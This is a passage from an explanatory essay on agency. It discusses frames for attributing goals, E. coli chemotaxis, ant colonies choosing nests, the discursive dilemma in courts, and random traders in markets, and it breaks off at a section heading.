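The result of the test also depends on which variables the observer puts in the model. Kenton and colleagues give an example with three variables: a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and the accuracy of its readings. If the model includes all three, the procedure labels the blueprint a decision and accuracy the goal. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If the observer leaves out accuracy, the thermometer becomes the goal. MacDermott and colleagues describe a man who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. If the sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that includes only the sprinkler and the grass, though he may still walk around his garden.

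Abel and colleagues argue that each of the four conditions for agency depends on such a choice. They call the set of choices a frame.

- Boundary: Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, an observer could count the stick as part of the person or as part of the surroundings.
- Source of action: as with the thermometer, the answer depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
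- Goals: an observer could say that a broken thermostat, stuck at 20 degrees, has the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. Dismissing this goal as meaningless requires some further principle.
- Adaptation: a working thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, but it never changes its rule. It is adaptive if changes of output count, and not if only changes of rule count.

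Kenton and colleagues' conclusion about the thermostat depends partly on their choice to count only changes of rule. Abel and colleagues call such choices arbitrary. Their argument is informal, and they leave a proof and an exact definition of a frame to later work.

Besides the maze without cheese, Rajcic and Søgaard offer another argument against objective measurement, that goals have no definite level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want that particular piece, any cheese, or to stop being hungry, and it might want to eat now or later. However precisely an observer describes the goal, a more precise description will also fit the behaviour.

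Experiments can answer part of this argument. If the mouse ignores the cheese after a large meal, it probably wanted to stop being hungry. If it runs just as readily to cream cheese, it didn't want one particular variety. Finer descriptions will always remain, but experiments can show that some descriptions are wrong.

Rajcic and Søgaard also looked for goals inside simple systems. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained two types of classifier to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. Neither type did better than chance, and they conclude that networks do not encode goals directly. This is weak evidence, because a different classifier might have succeeded, and testing the networks on both tasks would presumably have shown which task each had learned. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that measures of goal-directedness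 can be useful in practice, as long as researchers make their assumptions clear.

Even if every verdict about agency depends on a frame, it need not be arbitrary. A passenger sitting on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. An observer can choose either frame, but that choice then fixes the speed. Similarly, once an observer decides to count only changes of rule and to try swapping the heater for an air conditioner, the thermostat fails as a matter of fact. The comparison is imperfect, because physicists have an exact formula for converting speeds between frames and nobody has an equivalent for agency. But some frames for agency predict better than others, which gives observers a reason to prefer them. Abel and colleagues suggest that Dennett's approach could become a principle for choosing frames by their power to predict or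 explain.

A heated house can be described in two ways. In the first, the thermostat is an agent that wants the room to be at 20 degrees. In the second, the thermostat is a switch, and the agent is the woman who lives there. In an ordinary winter, both descriptions predict that the heater will come on when the room gets cold. But if an electrician connects the thermostat to the air conditioner by mistake, the predictions differ. The first description suggests that the thermostat will learn to turn on the air conditioner only when the room is too hot, which is false whichever description someone prefers. The second predicts that the air conditioner will go on chilling a cold room until the woman notices, turns it off and calls the electrician back.

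This ranking depends on which changes matter to the observer. If nobody ever rewires the house, the two descriptions predict the heater's behaviour equally well, and it does no harm to say that the thermostat wants the room to be warm. But if one description predicts correctly in more situations and is no worse in the rest, anyone who might face the additional situations has a reason to use it.

Sometimes neither description is better in every respect. Kenton and colleagues discuss a learning program in which one part chooses actions and another predicts the rewards. In a detailed model, the two parts are separate agents with different goals, while in a coarser model the program is a single agent. The detailed model is more useful to an engineer who wants to change one part. The coarser model is simpler and shows more directly that the program as a whole is trying to influence its reward.

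## A bacterium that swims by chance

An *Escherichia coli* cell, like a thermostat, has only two options. It can swim forwards or tumble on the spot, and it cannot control which way it faces after a tumble. Yet these bacteria, which live in the human gut, find their way to food. Biologists call this chemotaxis, or movement guided by chemicals, and it is a standard example in arguments about whether a single cell can be an agent.

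### Runs and tumbles

The cell is about a thousandth of a millimetre across and swims by turning about six thin filaments, each with a rotary motor at its base. When the motors turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forwards in a "run". When the motors turn clockwise, the filaments work separately and the cell tumbles. According to *A Physicist Looks at Bacterial Chemotaxis* (Berg, 1988), runs last about 1 second on average and tumbles about 0.1 seconds, and each new run starts in a more or less random direction.

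Howard Berg and Douglas Brown measured this in 1972 by tracking single cells in three dimensions. In one of their tracks, reproduced in Lecuit's *Cellular Motility*, a cell made 26 runs in 29.5 seconds at an average speed of 21 micrometres a second. Berg and Brown found that a run was equally likely to end at any moment, however long it had lasted, and that its length did not predict the length of the next. Tumble lengths were just as irregular, averaging 0.14 seconds under the same conditions, according to *Distribution of reorientation during bacterial tumbles* (Saragosti, Silberzan and Buguin, 2012). The cell's path in uniform surroundings is therefore a random process.

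Runs last longer when they carry the cell toward a higher concentration of an attractant, such as the amino acid aspartate. The cell can't find that direction by comparing the concentrations at its front and back. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland calculated that in a gradient bacteria readily follow, the concentrations at the two ends of a cell differ by only one part in ten thousand. With perhaps 60 molecules near each end, chance variation of about eight molecules would hide the difference.

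Macnab and Koshland showed that bacteria compare concentrations over time instead. They suddenly mixed *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with more or less attractant than before. For a while, cells moved to a higher concentration swam smoothly, as if climbing a gradient, and cells moved to a lower one tumbled. The concentration was by then the same everywhere, so the experiment showed that a bacterium can respond wrongly to its surroundings.

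The comparison depends on two chemical processes that run at different speeds. CheA, an enzyme attached to the receptors, activates a protein called CheY, which then binds to the motors and causes clockwise rotation (Park 2010, *Interdependence of behavioural variability*). When attractant binds to the receptors, CheA becomes less active, so it activates less CheY and the cell tumbles less often. Over the next several seconds, another enzyme attaches methyl groups to the receptors and brings CheA's activity back to its earlier level, even if the attractant is still there. This process, called adaptation, keeps the cell sensitive to changes across a wide range of concentrations.

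Berg describes experiments that measured how long this chemical memory lasts. Researchers fixed cells to glass by a single filament, so that the motor turned the cell's body, and released brief pulses of attractant beside them. A pulse made anticlockwise rotation more likely for about a second and then less likely for another three, by the same total amount. A swimming cell's odds of tumbling therefore depend on how the attractant level over the past second compares with the level over the three seconds before it. Berg argues that this timing suits the task, because chance fluctuations would hide the signal if the cell averaged over a shorter period. During a much longer one, the cell would tumble several times, and the record would cover directions in which it was no longer swimming.

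The signal sets only the rates at which the motors switch direction, and the moment of each switch is random. Even motors on the same cell switch at different times. The cell can still drift up the gradient, as a simplified example shows. Suppose it moves along a line at 20 micrometres a second and is equally likely to go up or down the gradient after each tumble. Its runs last 1.2 seconds on average when it is going up and 0.8 seconds when it is going down. If we ignore the time spent tumbling, an average run up and an average run down together take 2 seconds and carry the cell 24 − 16 = 8 micrometres up the gradient, which is a drift of 4 micrometres a second.

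Someone who watched only a few runs would probably miss this. Half the runs go the wrong way, and run lengths vary so much that 40 per cent of the time, a run down lasts longer than a run up. After 100 runs, the average cell is 400 micrometres further up, but about 8 per cent of cells are still below where they started.

Real cells drift more slowly than the one in the example. Berg calls *E. coli* an "optimist" because it lengthens its runs up a gradient but doesn't shorten those down it. If the downward run in the example lasts 1 second instead of 0.8, the drift falls to 1.8 micrometres a second, close to the 1.7 that Berg reports from a simulation of 100 cells.

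Some mutants swim but cannot follow a gradient. Lecuit also reproduces work from 1967 by John Armstrong, Julius Adler and Margaret Dahl, who put bacteria in the middle of a plate of soft nutrient jelly. Normal cells use up the food around them, creating a gradient that they follow outwards in rings. Armstrong and colleagues took cells that had stayed in the middle, moved them to a new plate, and did this ten times. This left them with 40 mutants that had normal filaments and swam vigorously but never formed rings. The mutant they studied most closely grew normally and consumed the amino acid serine, but swam at random and did not respond to gradients of serine, glucose or oxygen.

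The mutants can move and feed, but the chemicals around them don't affect where they go. In this respect they are like a coin, whose odds are the same in every situation. A normal cell's individual tumbles are as unpredictable as coin tosses, but how often it tumbles depends on its surroundings, in a way that usually brings it closer to food.

### How little information is enough

A cell would need about 1 bit of information per run, the answer to one yes-or-no question, to establish before each tumble whether conditions were improving. In *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited* (2021), Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues measured how much information a cell gets. They held cells in place, changed the concentration of an attractant in small steps, and used fluorescent proteins to measure how strongly CheA's activity responded and how much it fluctuated by itself. They combined these measurements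 with tracks of freely swimming cells and found that a typical cell got about 0.01 bits a second in shallow gradients.

They also worked out the fastest that any cell could climb with a given amount of information:

v/v₀ ≤ F × √( ln 2 × I / (12 × D) )

Here v is the drift speed up the gradient, v₀ is the swimming speed, and I is the information in bits per second. D measures how quickly jostling by water molecules turns the cell off course, and F, which was 0.53 for a typical cell, depends on how it runs and tumbles. Because of the square root, a cell needs very little information to climb, and 0.01 bits a second is enough for it to drift up at about 6 per cent of its swimming speed. The cells reached about 66 per cent of their limit. Where the concentration rose by about 2 per cent every tenth of a millimetre, for example, they drifted up at roughly 0.9 micrometres a second, or 4 per cent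 of their swimming speed.

So little information also means that knowing the gradient barely helps an observer predict the next tumble. The mouse that went to the cheese 80 per cent of the time showed 0.19 nats of goal-directedness in a single choice. At a hundredth of a bit, or 0.007 nats, per second, a bacterium would need almost half a minute to provide as much evidence. A purely behavioural test could easily misclassify the movement in a short film of one cell as a random walk, but it would detect the pattern in a long enough record.

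Later studies investigated why the cell gets so little information. Attractant molecules reach its surface at random, so even a perfect sensor would leave some uncertainty. *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules* (Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues, 2024) reports that *E. coli* captures only about 1 per cent of the information available to a perfect sensor in shallow gradients, and about 10 per cent in the steepest gradient considered. Noise in the cell's own signalling accounts for the loss. *E. coli chemosensing accuracy is not limited by stochastic molecule arrivals* (Kamino, 2026) also reports a shortfall of two orders of magnitude. Another version of the 2024 paper adds that climbing speed scales with the square root of the information, so a perfect sensor would make the cell about three times as fast in the steepest gradient.

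These figures measure how well the cell climbs, as if climbing were its goal. Mattingly and colleagues suggest that natural selection may also have favoured other abilities, such as staying near a peak after reaching it. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, mentions a theory that the cell's strategy secures the highest guaranteed intake, however the food is distributed, and another that occasional very long runs help it explore patchy surroundings. A cell that looks inefficient at climbing might be doing well at one of these.

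### Goals from self-maintenance

Philosophers and biologists can agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the cell is an agent. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman thinks it is. In *Investigations* (2000), he defined an autonomous agent as something that can reproduce itself and carry out at least one thermodynamic work cycle, meaning it can repeatedly harness energy to do work, as an engine does. A bacterium swimming towards sugar was one of his examples.

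According to Babcock and McShea's *Agency as Internal Control*, Alvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio also count the bacterium as a minimal agent. Like Barandiaran and colleagues, they base this on self-maintenance. Sugar helps keep the cell alive, whereas a room at 20 degrees does not help maintain the thermostat.

But the cell follows particular chemicals, which are not always good for it. In 1969, Adler reported that mutants unable to digest the sugar galactose still swam towards it. Normal *E. coli* can live on glycerol but aren't attracted to it. A single cell doesn't change its rule when the rule stops helping it, so it would fail the test where we change its world, much as the thermostat did.

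Defenders of self-maintenance can reply that the galactose mutant is making a mistake by its own standard, because it goes hungry itself. If somebody connects a thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the person in the cold room suffers and the thermostat loses nothing. This difference is real, and it shows that things can go well or badly for the cell. But a plant in a dark cupboard is also badly off, and that alone doesn't make anything it does an attempt to reach the light. The case for the cell's agency needs both the standard and the steering, because one can exist without the other.

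### Learning and internal control

Every *E. coli* cell inherits its rule for tumbling, and some philosophers think this disqualifies it as an agent. Fred Dretske argued that a creature acts for its own reasons only if the meaning of its inner states helps explain the behavior they cause, and that learning makes this happen. A rat that has often found food after hearing a bell runs to the feeder because the bell has signaled food in its own experience. CheA's activity also carries information about food, but the explanation for why it leads to tumbling lies in the cell's ancestry.

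Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, reaches a similar conclusion by asking what control requires. He argues that an agent must own the mechanism that produces its behaviour, and that it can come to own it only by learning. He accepts that people are therefore not agents at birth. His main example is a program that gets from input to output through a network of links, each with a certain probability, and strengthens the links that have led to success. In one game, an attacker displays an arrow before moving left or right, and the program has to block the attacker. It has to learn what the arrows mean by trial and error. After learning, it still chooses its moves by chance, so Räz's objection to *E. coli* cannot be that the bacterium behaves randomly.

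The bacterium's four-second memory doesn't meet Räz's requirement. He says that learning must make behaviour depend on the past, but that such dependence is not enough for control. This memory would not make a cell better at climbing its hundredth gradient than its first. What biologists call adaptation resets the receptors but doesn't change the rule for tumbling.

But learning has to start from something inherited. Programmers chose how Räz's program strengthens its links and what counts as success. Evolution did much the same for the rat. If an inherited rule for tumbling doesn't belong to the cell, it is unclear why the results of an inherited rule for learning belong to the rat. Räz describes designers as gradually handing control over to a program. That makes it plausible that learning increases agency, which is a weaker claim than that agency requires learning.

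Babcock and McShea care less about how a system acquired its control than about where the control lies. In their view, something larger always directs a goal-directed thing, as sunlight directs a sunflower. If the directing structure and the part it directs are both inside the organism, the organism is directing itself, and they call this agency. A swimmer is acting as an agent if she leaves the shore to escape noisy children, because her own wants direct her muscles, but not if a current drags her out. The more layers of internal direction a system has, the more agency it can have, so a dung beetle ranks above a bacterium and a bacterium above a falling rock. They also allow a hurricane some agency, since its rotation shapes the eye inside it.

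Babcock and McShea conclude that a bacterium has more agency when there is no gradient to follow. In a gradient, the food partly directs it, while elsewhere it goes wherever its own mechanisms take it. They expect that Moreno and Mossio would disagree, because aimless swimming doesn't help to maintain the cell. Babcock and McShea don't see this as a problem, since they think agency is most useful in moderation. They say that a bacterium that stays outside a gradient is fully an agent but starves.

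Another of Babcock and McShea's examples makes this hard to accept. Someone who throws dice, they say, causes them to land as they do but doesn't control the result. For one thing to control another, changes in the first must reliably produce changes in the second. In uniform surroundings, the cell has no more control over where it ends up than the thrower has over the dice. In a gradient, its internal signals matter to where it goes, which looks like a gain in control. Babcock and McShea could answer that they mean control over the motors, not the destination, but the cell's signals act on its motors in a gradient too.

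### Insects as the model case

Most of these arguments take people as the clear case of agency and ask whether a bacterium is similar enough. The philosopher Don Ross argues in *Why people are atypical agents* (2002) that philosophers should instead take simple goal-directed systems governed by feedback, such as insects, as the model. People would then count as agents only by extension, as countries and corporations do.

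On Ross's view, a bacterium is close to a typical agent. An advantage of this view is that biologists can specify what a bacterium responds to and how, which is rarely possible for a person. But a thermostat is also a simple system governed by feedback, so Ross's starting point makes it harder to deny that a thermostat is an agent. His view also implies that only a few unusual agents act for reasons, which Davidson thought essential to agency.

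### Whether biologists need the concept

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne complained in 2025 that biological agency is a concept without a research programme. *A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) cites them and says that biologists often use "agency" to label behaviour they don't yet understand, in a way that no experiment could refute. The history of chemotaxis supports the complaint. Researchers worked out the receptors, memory and motors by studying mutants and chemical reactions, without having to decide whether the cell was an agent.

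Ball is more hopeful. Newton's laws predict the path of a cannonball dropped from a tower, but the easiest way to predict the path of a dropped pigeon is to assume that it doesn't want to hit the ground. He also suggests that researchers might make more progress against cancer if they treated a cancer cell as an agent with goals instead of an object driven by its mutations. A treatment found this way would answer DiFrisco and Gawne, but so far the idea is only a suggestion.

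López-Díaz and Gershenson try to supply the missing programme by separating four properties that biologists often confuse:

- Autonomy: the system regenerates the structures on which it depends.
- Goal-directedness: what it does tends to keep it viable.
- Agency: its own organisation adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- Open-endedness: it can change what it is able to sense and do, and what counts as success.

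They derive these distinctions by deleting particular relations from a formal diagram of a self-producing system and asking which properties remain. They also propose measurable signs of each property, so that an experiment could count against calling something an agent. They think goal-directedness alone is too broad a criterion, because flames and hurricanes also persist in a stable form, and that accounts like Moreno and Mossio's risk treating agency as something that comes with life and needs no explanation.

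Under their definition, whether *E. coli* is an agent seems to depend on whether its memory amounts to anticipation. A cell that extends a run because the past second was better than the three before it acts as if the improvement will continue, and in Macnab and Koshland's mixing experiment it didn't. But the mechanism only compares two stretches of the past, and a thermostat that switched off early whenever the room was warming quickly could be said to anticipate in the same way. López-Díaz and Gershenson would presumably exclude the thermostat because it doesn't produce its own parts. DiFrisco and Gawne could still ask what an experimenter would learn by calling the cell's response anticipation. The proposed measurements will answer that question if they reveal something that the study of receptors and enzymes has missed.

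### The cell's goal or natural selection's

Even if the bacterium has a goal, the goal may not be its own. Ball quotes the biologist Ernst Mayr, who held that living things owe their goal-directedness to "an evolved program", which biologists usually equate with the genome. This makes the cell look like a thermostat, with natural selection in place of the engineer. The mutant that swims towards useless galactose fits the comparison, since it follows a rule that served its ancestors.

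But natural selection doesn't want anything, unlike an engineer who wants the room to be warm. Today's cells seek food because cells that found it left more descendants, and this explanation doesn't require the goal to belong to anything other than the cell. Mattingly and colleagues note that researchers have also selected laboratory strains for chemotaxis by letting cells migrate together, while Armstrong and colleagues selected for its absence. If a goal belonged to whoever did the selecting, a laboratory strain's goal of finding aspartate would partly belong to the biologists, who had no use for aspartate except to attract bacteria.

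For a feeding bacterium, it rarely matters whether we define its goal by self-maintenance or by what selection favoured, because food serves both. The two definitions conflict when a cell destroys itself. Some *E. coli* cells burst and release toxins that kill competing strains, which can help relatives that are immune to the toxins. Selection can favour this bursting, as it favours the orderly death of unneeded cells in an animal's body, but a cell that bursts is not maintaining itself. Moreno and Mossio could say that the bursting cell is no longer acting as an agent, or that it helps to maintain something larger than a single cell.

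## An ant colony, a court and a market

If a bacterial cell helps to maintain something larger than itself by bursting, that larger thing might also be an agent, or it might only be a collection of cells. The same question arises for an ant colony, a court and a market, whose members already act individually. Each of these groups produces results that no single member chose, but that alone does not seem enough to make a group an agent. Drivers who all leave work at five produce a traffic jam that none of them chose, and few people would call the jam an agent.

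### How a colony picks a nest

*Temnothorax* ants live in hollow acorns, rotten twigs and cracks in rocks. These homes are fragile, so the colonies often have to move. *Information Certainty Determines Social and Private Information Use in Ants* describes how they choose a new nest. Scouts search separately, and a scout that finds a suitable place goes back and leads a nestmate to it, which is slow. The recruit inspects the nest and may start recruiting too. Scouts recruit faster to better nests, so these fill up sooner. Once the number of ants in a nest reaches a threshold, which biologists call a quorum, the scouts stop leading nestmates there and start carrying them and the brood, which is much faster.

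An ant colony can choose between nests without any ant comparing them. According to *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options*, a simple model reproduces the choices of real colonies. In the model, each ant either accepts a nest and recruits other ants to it, or rejects it and keeps looking.

Comparing options directly can lead to a well-known mistake. Suppose shoppers can't decide between a cheap camera that takes poor pictures and an expensive one that takes good pictures. The shop then adds a third, which costs as much as the expensive one but takes slightly worse pictures. Hardly anyone buys the third camera, but it makes the original expensive one look like a better deal, so more people choose it. Psychologists call the third camera a decoy.

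In 2009, Edwards and Pratt tested whether decoys would affect whole colonies' choice of nest. *Temnothorax* ants like dark nests with narrow entrances. Nest A was dark but had an entrance of only average quality, while nest B had a narrow entrance but was bright (Sulis 2023, *Collective Intelligence and Neurodynamics*). The 26 colonies split about equally between them, according to Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals*. The experimenters then added a decoy, an inferior nest such as one that resembled B but was even brighter. The decoys did not affect the colonies' choices.

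In *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated worker ants and whole colonies a choice between two nests, with or without an unattractive decoy. The isolated ants switched their preference between the two nests after visiting the decoy, while the colonies kept the same preference with or without it.

This is more surprising than the familiar finding that groups cancel out their members' random errors. If many people guess the weight of an ox, some guess too high and others too low, so the average can be close. But averaging doesn't remove an error that everyone shares, and the decoy pushed the lone ants in a consistent direction. Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, explain how a colony avoids this error. An ant has to visit several nests before the decoy can mislead her, and the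 colony often reaches a quorum before any one ant has visited that many.

For the same reason, colonies cope better than isolated workers with many options. When experimenters offered four good and four poor nests instead of one of each, isolated workers chose almost at random, while colonies chose as well as before.

In *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018) tested this explanation by timing how long individual ants and colonies took to choose a nest. They destroyed the ants' nest and offered a good one with a small entrance, a poor one with a large entrance, or both. An ant that compares nests should take longer when there are two. A colony whose scouts assess the nests separately should work more like a race, in which the first nest to reach the threshold wins.

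If a colony chooses whichever of two nests fills first, it decides faster on average than if it has only one. Suppose the good nest takes either 60 or 120 minutes to fill, with equal probability, and the poor one takes either 100 or 200. Alone, they take 90 and 150 minutes on average, but when both are available, the first to fill takes 85. The poor nest fills first only if it takes 100 minutes and the good one takes 120, so when the colony chooses the poor nest, it does so 50 minutes faster than that nest's average alone. When it chooses the good nest, it takes 80 minutes on average, only 10 fewer than with that nest alone. Real colonies did choose faster when they had two nests, and the difference was clear when they chose the poor one and undetectable when they chose the good one. Lone ants took longer with two nests than with one.

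The colony's method has drawbacks. In this experiment, colonies chose the poor nest about 18 per cent of the time and lone ants about 16 per cent, so the colonies were faster but no more accurate. National Geographic's *Madness of crowds* reports another test, in which lone ants did better than colonies when the choice was easy. Sulis also describes colonies that had visited a mediocre nest before they needed a new one. When they later had to move, they tended to avoid the nest they had visited, even if the unfamiliar alternative was worse.

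Slime moulds, which connect food sources with a network of tubes, do change their preferences among foods when a researcher adds another. Nicolis, Zabzina and colleagues (2011), in *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback*, modelled groups in which each commitment to an option attracts more. In their model, the best strength of attraction depends on the number of options, so a group that chooses well among four can choose badly between two. They suggest that strong attraction makes slime moulds vulnerable to added options, and that slow recruitment protects the ants.

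The decoy experiment gives an observer a reason to attribute preferences to the colony as well as to its workers. Someone who knows which nest a colony prefers can predict where it will go without knowing what other nests are available, but to predict a lone ant's choice they also have to know about the decoy. Consistent preferences aren't enough to make the colony an agent, though, since Dennett's lectern is consistent too.

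The comparison is somewhat unfair to the workers. Sasaki and colleagues point out that workers rarely decide anything alone and did not evolve to succeed alone. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) links the workers' cooperation to their shared evolutionary interest in the colony's success. The clearest sign that a colony has a goal of its own would be a case where it pursues one thing and its workers another, but this shared interest makes such a case hard to find.

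### Cells in a body

The biologist Michael Levin argues in *The Computational Boundary of a "Self"* (2019) that a body is a collective of cells whose goals are larger than those of its members. He compares agents by the scale of the states they work to bring about, which he calls a cognitive light cone. A lone cell regulates conditions in and around itself over a short time, while cells in an embryo together build a face thousands of times larger than any of them.

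Levin thinks direct connections between cells make this possible. Many neighbouring cells share small channels called gap junctions, through which ions and other signals pass. These signals don't show which cell they came from, so a cell can't easily separate its own history from its neighbours'. The cells then respond to shared information, and their separate goals merge into a goal for the tissue. Levin describes cancer as the reverse, in which a cell stops sharing signals with its neighbours, goes back to looking after itself, and treats the rest of the body as its surroundings.

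In 2012, Levin and his colleagues Laura Vandenberg and Dany Adams reported on tadpoles whose eyes, jaws and other features started in the wrong places. As the tadpoles grew, many of these features moved along unusual paths and ended up in roughly normal positions. If each feature had travelled a fixed distance in a fixed direction, the faces would have stayed abnormal.

But a marble in a bowl also reaches the bottom from many starting points, and we can explain this without giving it a goal. In *Biological Theory*, Richard Watson suggests a stricter criterion. He measures a system's agency by how well it resolves conflicts, or "frustrations", between its parts, which can require it to accept a loss now for a larger gain later. The marble fails this criterion because it never climbs out of a shallow bowl to reach a deeper one.

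In a small example, four cells form two pairs, and each cell can be in state A or B. A match within a pair is worth 3, and a match between cells from different pairs is worth 1. If one pair is in A and the other in B, the total is 6. If all four cells were in the same state, it would be 10. But no cell switches, because a cell that switches alone loses 3 and gains only 2, so the total would have to fall to 5 before it could rise to 10.

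Suppose that accidents have often left all four cells in the same state, and that the link between two cells grows stronger whenever they match. Once the links between the pairs have grown from 1 to 2, a cell that switches loses 3 and gains 4, so it switches and its partner follows. Measured by the original values, the system has gone from 6 to 5 to 10. Each cell is as simple as before, but the cells now influence each other differently. Watson argues that a competence can belong to the system, rather than to its parts or its designer, when it depends on relationships that experience has altered in this way. He doesn't assume that anything rewards the system as a whole for the changes.

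On this measure, a whole can have more agency than its parts combined, even though its behaviour depends entirely on theirs. Unless the workers' experience changes how they recruit one another, the ants' consistent choice of nest would seem to count for less, because it comes from inherited rules for recruiting.

### Three judges and one verdict

Ants in a colony don't argue about what the colony should believe. Judges do, and even if each of them reasons perfectly, the court can end up contradicting itself. Suppose a defendant must pay damages only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. Three judges reach the following views:

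| | Was the contract valid? | Did the defendant break it? | Must the defendant pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A majority accepts each of the two premises, but a majority also rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to cases like this in the 1980s. The philosopher Philip Pettit later named the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it affects any group that must give reasons for what it does.

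Christian List and Pettit made it central to their book *Group Agency* (2011). They hold that an agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how it requires things to be, and the ability to act when the two don't match. Their simplest example is a small robot that moves around a table, looks for cylinders that have fallen over and sets them upright. These conditions don't require an agent to have only one body. But a court that held the views in the bottom row could not act on them, because the first two imply that it should award damages and the third implies that it should not.

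In 2002, List and Pettit proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered any fixed rule that turns the members' views into the group's, and asked for four things:

- The rule works for every combination of consistent views that the members might hold.
- The group's own views are consistent, and for each question it accepts either a statement or its denial.
- All members count equally.
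- The group's view on a statement depends only on the members' views on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule can satisfy all four when the questions are linked as the judges' questions are. In the table, two of the three judges accept "the contract was valid", two accept "the defendant broke it", and two accept "the defendant need not pay". The rule must count all members equally, so only the number of supporters can matter. It must also treat every statement the same way, so the court has to accept all three or reject all three. Accepting them is contradictory, and so is rejecting them, because the court would then hold that there was no valid contract and no breach, but that the defendant must pay.

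A group therefore has to give something up. The court could let Judge A decide everything, but then its views would just be hers. It could require unanimity, but then it would often have no view. It could also pick one judge at random and adopt all her views, which would be consistent because each judge's views are. But if it drew a judge separately for each question, it would contradict itself about 48 per cent of the time (13 times in 27). Both procedures are random, but only the first reliably gives the court views it can act on.

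List and Pettit give most attention to the premise-based procedure. The judges vote on the contract and on the breach, and the court accepts whatever follows from those votes. Here it orders the defendant to pay, although two of the three judges think the defendant shouldn't. With three premises, a group can even reach a conclusion that every member rejects. Pettit describes employees deciding whether to give up a pay rise to make their workplace safer. They should do so if the danger is serious, the safety measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees rejects a different premise, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each premise has a majority of two to one, so the group is committed to making it.

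The court's verdict can also change while every judge's own verdict stays the same. Suppose Judges B and C both think that there was no valid contract, though the defendant did what the contract forbade. A still says that the defendant must pay, and B and C still say no. But a majority now rejects the premise that the contract was valid, so the court decides for the defendant. The judges' views on all the questions together determine the court's verdict, but their views on payment alone do not. List and Pettit infer that talk about what a group thinks is not just shorthand for what its members think about the same question.

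The procedure depends on the judges' honesty. Judge B believes the contract was valid but doesn't want the defendant to pay. If B votes that the contract was invalid, that premise loses its majority and the defendant doesn't have to pay. Judges have a motive to do this if they care more about the outcome than about the reasons. The court keeps a point of view separate from its members' only as long as they accept decisions that most of them would have made differently.

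A group's decisions also need to be consistent over time. A club might vote in March not to spend its savings, in June to build a new hall, and in September not to raise its fees. A different majority could support each decision for good reasons, yet together the decisions would leave the club no way to pay for the hall. To act on a plan, the club must sometimes keep to its earlier decisions even when a present majority disagrees, much as a court follows precedent.

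### Traders who bid at random

A market has no procedure for forming a common view, yet economists often credit it with a kind of intelligence. In 1993, Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested how much of that intelligence comes from the traders by comparing people with computer programs that named prices at random. Each buyer had a value for the goods, and each seller had a cost. If a buyer with a value of 10 buys from a seller with a cost of 2, the trade creates a gain of 8, however they divide it.

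When the random programs could name any price up to a limit, they lost much of the possible gain, including about half of it in one of the five markets. Gode and Sunder then added a rule that no program could buy for more than its value or sell for less than its cost. With this rule, the programs captured about 99 per cent of the possible gain, roughly as much as people did.

A market with four traders shows why. One buyer values the goods at 10 and the other at 6, and the sellers' costs are 2 and 8. The best result is a single trade between the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, for a gain of 8. Suppose buyers and sellers meet in random pairs, name random prices between 0 and 10, and trade if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. Without the rule, everyone eventually trades, and the total gain is (10 + 6) − (2 + 8) = 6, or 75 per cent of the maximum.

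With the rule, the best pair, the buyer at 10 and the seller at 2, agree at 40 per cent of their meetings. The buyer at 10 and the seller at 8 agree at 10 per cent, and the buyer at 6 and the seller at 2 at about 17 per cent. The other pair can never agree. The best trade happens first 60 per cent of the time, which gives a gain of 8 and leaves two traders who can't trade with each other. The rest of the time there are two trades, with a total gain of 6. The average gain is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 6 = 7.2, or 90 per cent of the maximum. The pair with the most to gain is the most likely to agree, even though no trader is trying to gain anything.

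Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten objected in *Zero Is Not Enough* (1997) that the random traders do much worse at setting prices. Gode and Sunder had also reported that prices moved towards the level where supply equals demand, as economic theory predicts, but Cliff and Bruten showed that this depended on the shape of supply and demand in the markets Gode and Sunder chose. Suppose every buyer values the good at 10, every seller has a cost of 2, and there are more sellers than buyers. Sellers who wanted to trade would undercut each other until the price was close to 2. Random traders who split the difference between their two prices would trade at 6 on average, however many extra sellers there were. Cliff and Bruten got much better prices from simple learning programs that raised or lowered their profit margins after seeing what others offered and accepted.

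The criticism doesn't change the 99 per cent figure, since the extra sellers don't prevent any buyer from making a worthwhile purchase. But it shows that the result depends little on anything like a goal. The random market gets close to the greatest possible gain much as a gas spreads evenly through its container, although no molecule is trying to spread out.

The thermostat failed a test that changes what a system's actions bring about. The same test gives a similar result for markets with more capable traders. Suppose every trade in the small market also did 9 worth of damage to people living nearby. The total would then be highest with no trades. Random traders would keep trading, and so would people who cared only about their own profits. If a regulator noticed the damage and taxed each trade 9, trading would stop, but the regulator would be the one who had responded to the harm.

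Economists have good grounds for saying that a competitive market tends to produce a certain outcome, but that is a weaker claim than saying it has a goal, even if the proposed goal is only the traders' own gains and not everybody's welfare. If one seller bought out all the others, that seller could raise the price by holding back goods. This would reduce the traders' combined gain, and nothing about the market as a whole would work to restore it. Customers might look for substitutes and rival firms might move in, but each would act for their own reasons.

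### The case against group agents

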